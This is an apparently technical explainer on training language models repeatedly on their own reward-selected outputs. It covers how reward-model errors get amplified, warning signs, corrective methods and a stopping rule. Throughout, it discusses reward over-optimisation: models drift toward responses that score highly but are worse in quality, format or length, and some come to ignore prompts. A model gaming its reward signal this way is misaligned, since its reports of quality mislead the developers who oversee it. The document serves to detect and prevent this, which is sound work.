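Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop that draws N candidates, keeps one with probability proportional to e^s, where s is its score, and trains the next model only on the kept samples. This is soft best-of-n on raw scores with λ = 1. They assume that scores have an upper limit s_max and that each new model reproduces the kept samples' distribution exactly. Each round then raises the mean of e^s by at least

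((N − 1) / N) · Var(e^s) / e^(s_max).

The mean score rises until the variance reaches zero, and the model ends up giving only the highest-scoring responses that the original model could produce. If N is very large, t rounds of selection give the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t.

The theorem is about scores, so it guarantees nothing about true quality when the scores are wrong. In a made-up example, 90% of the original model's responses are ordinary (score 0, quality 0), 9.5% are good (score 1, quality 1), and 0.5% are bad but overrated (score 2, quality −1). With very many candidates, each round multiplies a response's probability by e^s, where s is its score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

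| Round | Bad responses | Mean score | Variance of scores | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 42% | 1.23 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 71% | 1.67 | 0.31 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 88% | 1.87 | 0.13 | −0.77 |

Quality peaks in round 2, but the variance of the scores doesn't start to fall until round 4.

Mixing in enough data from a fixed source, such as human-written answers or the original model's responses, limits how far the model can move from that source. Let λ now be the ratio of selected to fixed data. If λ is below 1/(N − 1), the KL divergence from the fixed source never exceeds −log(1 − λ(N − 1)), while the mean of e^s stays above its starting level. For N = 4 and λ = 0.2, the limit is 0.92 nats. The condition is strict because selected samples must make up less than 1/N of the training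 data, or about 6% for N = 16.

A larger share may be safe in practice. Ferbach and colleagues repeatedly trained an image generator on its own outputs, selected by how confidently a classifier recognised them. The reward didn't directly favour any type of object, but the proportions of the ten types became unequal over the rounds. When real images made up two-thirds of the data, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose.

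#### Training with an imperfect verifier

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that accepts or rejects samples. Its theory covers linear regression, where the model estimates coefficients from noisy data. In each round, the current model generates data, the verifier accepts points close enough to what its own coefficients predict, and the next model learns only from the accepted points.

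Early rounds can help because the filter removes some of the noise in the first estimate. This benefit outweighs the verifier's bias if the bias is small and enough samples pass. But if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, the model eventually converges to the verifier's coefficients, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". Those coefficients are correct only if the verifier is unbiased.

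For example, suppose the true value of a single coefficient is 10, the verifier's value is 11, and the first estimate is 7. If each round closes 30% of the gap to 11, the next estimates are 8.2, 9.0, 9.6, 10.0 and 10.3, and they settle at 11. The best time to stop is after round 4, when the estimate is closest to 10. A looser filter that closed only 15% of the gap per round would slow convergence and move the best stopping point to about round 9, but the estimates would still settle at 11.

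Experiments with neural networks followed a similar pattern. A small language model repeatedly wrote news summaries and trained on the one-eighth of them that best matched reference summaries. Its test scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. A model that generated handwritten digits improved greatly with strong verifiers, but with weak ones it plateaued early or declined.

This theory best fits a pass-or-fail check. Top-1 and top-k always keep the highest-scoring samples, so Ferbach and colleagues' result describes them better.

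Even a perfect checker wouldn't remove every risk. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes programming experiments in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, although the reward was a genuine correctness check. Limiting how far the model could move didn't prevent this. Those experiments used reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning only on kept responses is probably more stable, for the reasons given in the first section.

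### Signs of failure and how to check them

#### Scores rise but independent ratings don't

The reward model's score is expected to rise in every round, whether or not the responses improve. ReST's second sampling step, for example, raised the score but not the human ratings. The developer should therefore have people rate responses to the same held-out prompts after each round. Each response should be a single sample from the new model, because selected responses would look better than what users receive.

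The plot of quality by score rank also needs new judgements in each round, because the old plot describes candidates from an earlier model.

Disagreement between reward models is a warning sign that is easier to check, but agreement is little reassurance. If five reward models all score a response 3, its quality may be 3, or it may be 1 and all five scores 2 too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that distinguishing these cases requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions in addition to the scores.

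#### Length or format drifts

Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries became too short when models were rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when they were rewarded for general quality. Assistant models overused formulaic answer formats. A developer can check for these changes by comparing each new model with the original on the same prompts and recording median length, the share of answers with lists or headings, and how often different prompts get the same opening sentence.

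That last figure helps detect an extreme failure. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites work in which models trained for a long time on their own majority answers learned to ignore the prompt and give a fixed reply. It also cites a study in which repeated fine-tuning raised first-attempt accuracy but made answers less varied and lowered performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Test prompts should therefore include some that are unlike the training prompts.

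To separate real improvement from a preference for length, raters can compare old and new responses of similar length.

#### Scores bunch together

If the candidates for each prompt have nearly equal scores, there is little left to select in another round. The developer can track the standard deviation of scores within each prompt and the number of clearly different answers. A low spread may mean that the model now answers well every time, or that it repeats one overrated answer, so someone has to read a sample of the answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) treats the variance of the reward as only a partial signal. In the made-up example above, 71% of responses were already bad when the variance first fell, so the signal would have come too late.

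### Corrections and what they cost

#### New labels for the reward model

The most direct correction is to collect new comparisons of the current model's responses and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning with a 410-million-parameter model. A much larger reward model stood in for human labellers and compared responses to 1,000 prompts in each round.

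Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest. In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at large distances. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

Restarting from the original model in every round was safest. A model that continued from an over-optimised one failed to recover, even with a retrained reward model. With filtered fine-tuning, a developer can likewise sample from the latest model but train the original one, as ReST-EM does. This discards damage to the latest model's weights but doesn't remove faults in the new training data.

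The cost is new labels in every round, plus reward-model training that takes longer as the data accumulates.

#### SAVE: updating without new labels

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model using its own scores. Its method, SAVE, adds a component that predicts the average score of the current model's responses to a prompt. SAVE treats responses that score well above this average as good and those well below it as bad, and ignores the rest. It then trains the reward model to separate the two groups further, while reinforcement learning continues to update the language model.

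With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on existing comparisons gave 76.4%. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored responses, as West-of-N does, gave 76.1% at best.

Wang and colleagues also trained new 4-billion-parameter language models. Using the improved reward model instead of the original raised the win rate from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2, and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions. The starting model had scored 31.9% on Arena-Hard, so training with the original reward model had lowered that score slightly. A language model judged both tests.

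SAVE needs no labels, but it needs several responses per prompt and extra training of the reward model. Like West-of-N, it would also further raise the scores of responses that the reward model consistently overrates, and only outside judgements can reveal this.

#### Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used five models that differed only in their random seeds. For best-of-n at inference, ensembles raised final true quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With these noisy labels, averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement did not.

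The ensembles also helped in reinforcement learning, but they needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance.

Shared errors limit the benefit. If J reward models have equal error variances and an average error correlation of c, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1) c)

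independent models would. Afrin and Shihab estimated this number at about 1.5 for a panel of four, which implies that c is about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. In the Gaussian example with N = 16, such a panel would raise the quality of top-1 selection from 1.25 to 1.37, while four independent models would raise it to 1.58. The real panel may be somewhat better than the estimate, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

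They also used reward models to select from 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Groups of five models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and their scores overstated the quality of the selected answers by less. This test was done at inference, and a small experiment with DPO training was inconclusive.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models at inference and in training. Ensembles whose members were built on separately pre-trained base models worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but all members still shared some faults, including the length and format problems described above. Each extra member adds a scoring pass for every candidate, and few developers can afford to pre-train several base models. Using reward models from different developers is cheaper, although those models may share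 training data.

#### Pessimistic reward models

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents PET, a method that trains a reward model to give lower scores to responses it may be overrating. PET repeatedly selects the highest-scoring of 64 candidates and lowers its score relative to a reference response. A second part of the loss keeps the reward model accurate on the original human comparisons, so training can lower a score only where the result still fits those comparisons.

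In summarisation tests with 1-billion-parameter models and a language model as judge, PET raised the best-of-64 win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the win rate was 40.8% with PET and 7.2% with the ordinary reward model. However, the ordinary reward model reached 40.2% with a KL penalty, so PET's advantage over normal practice in reinforcement learning was small.

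PET needs no new labels, only an extra stage of reward-model training in which many candidates are generated. This stage would have to be repeated as the language model changes, because it corrects only the overrated responses that its sampling model produces.

#### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty from its scores. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its prediction error is larger on unfamiliar responses, so they use that error as the penalty.

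They selected from 512 responses by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the share of correct answers:

| Test | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best, which suggests that using its scores made selection worse. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long wrong answer first among 1,000. That answer also lacked the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

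The method adds computation equal to about one more reward-model pass per candidate. Yu and colleagues tested it only at inference, so they didn't have to decide whether to retrain the small network between rounds of training. If the developer retrains it on each new model's responses, a spreading fault enters its training data and escapes the penalty. A fixed network may penalise real improvements as well as faults, if the improvements look unlike the original model's responses.

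### When to stop

A developer can use independent ratings to decide after each round whether to continue:

1. Before the first round, set aside 400 prompts that selection and training will never use.
2. After each round, generate one response to each prompt from the new model and one from the best model so far.
3. Ask raters to choose the better response, without telling them the scores or which model wrote it. Count a tie as half a win.
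4. Continue if the new model wins at least 55% of comparisons and serious failures haven't clearly increased. Otherwise, stop and keep the earlier model.

With 400 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, so the 55% cutoff is two standard errors above an even result. A new model that is no better would pass about 2% of the time, one with a true win rate of 53% about 21% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 60% about 98% of the time. A developer who cares about a gain of 3 points needs more prompts. With 1,600, the cutoff can be lowered to 52.5%.

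The figures in this table are made up. The starting model has a mean score of 0, a median length of 180 words and 6 serious failures in 400 responses.

| Round | Mean score | Median length, in words | Win rate against the best earlier model | Serious failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 195 | 62% | 6 | Continue |
| 2 | 1.9 | 220 | 56% | 7 | Continue |
| 3 | 2.5 | 290 | 51% | 15 | Stop, keep round 2 |
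| 4 | 2.9 | 380 | 44% | 31 | Not run under the rule |

The score rises in every round, so relying on it would never have stopped the process. In round 3, the win rate is too close to 50% to show an improvement, and it may be too high if the raters tend to prefer longer answers. The increase from 7 to 15 serious failures could be chance, but it's another reason to stop. Round 4 shows what might have happened without the rule. Its model is still compared with the one from round 2, because the round 3 model never became the best model.

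After stopping, the developer can read the round 3 failures, correct the reward model and try another round. The new round should start from the round 2 model or the original, because Wolf and colleagues found it hard to repair an over-optimised model by training it further. The developer should also test the final model on new prompts, having used the ratings on the original 400 to help choose it.
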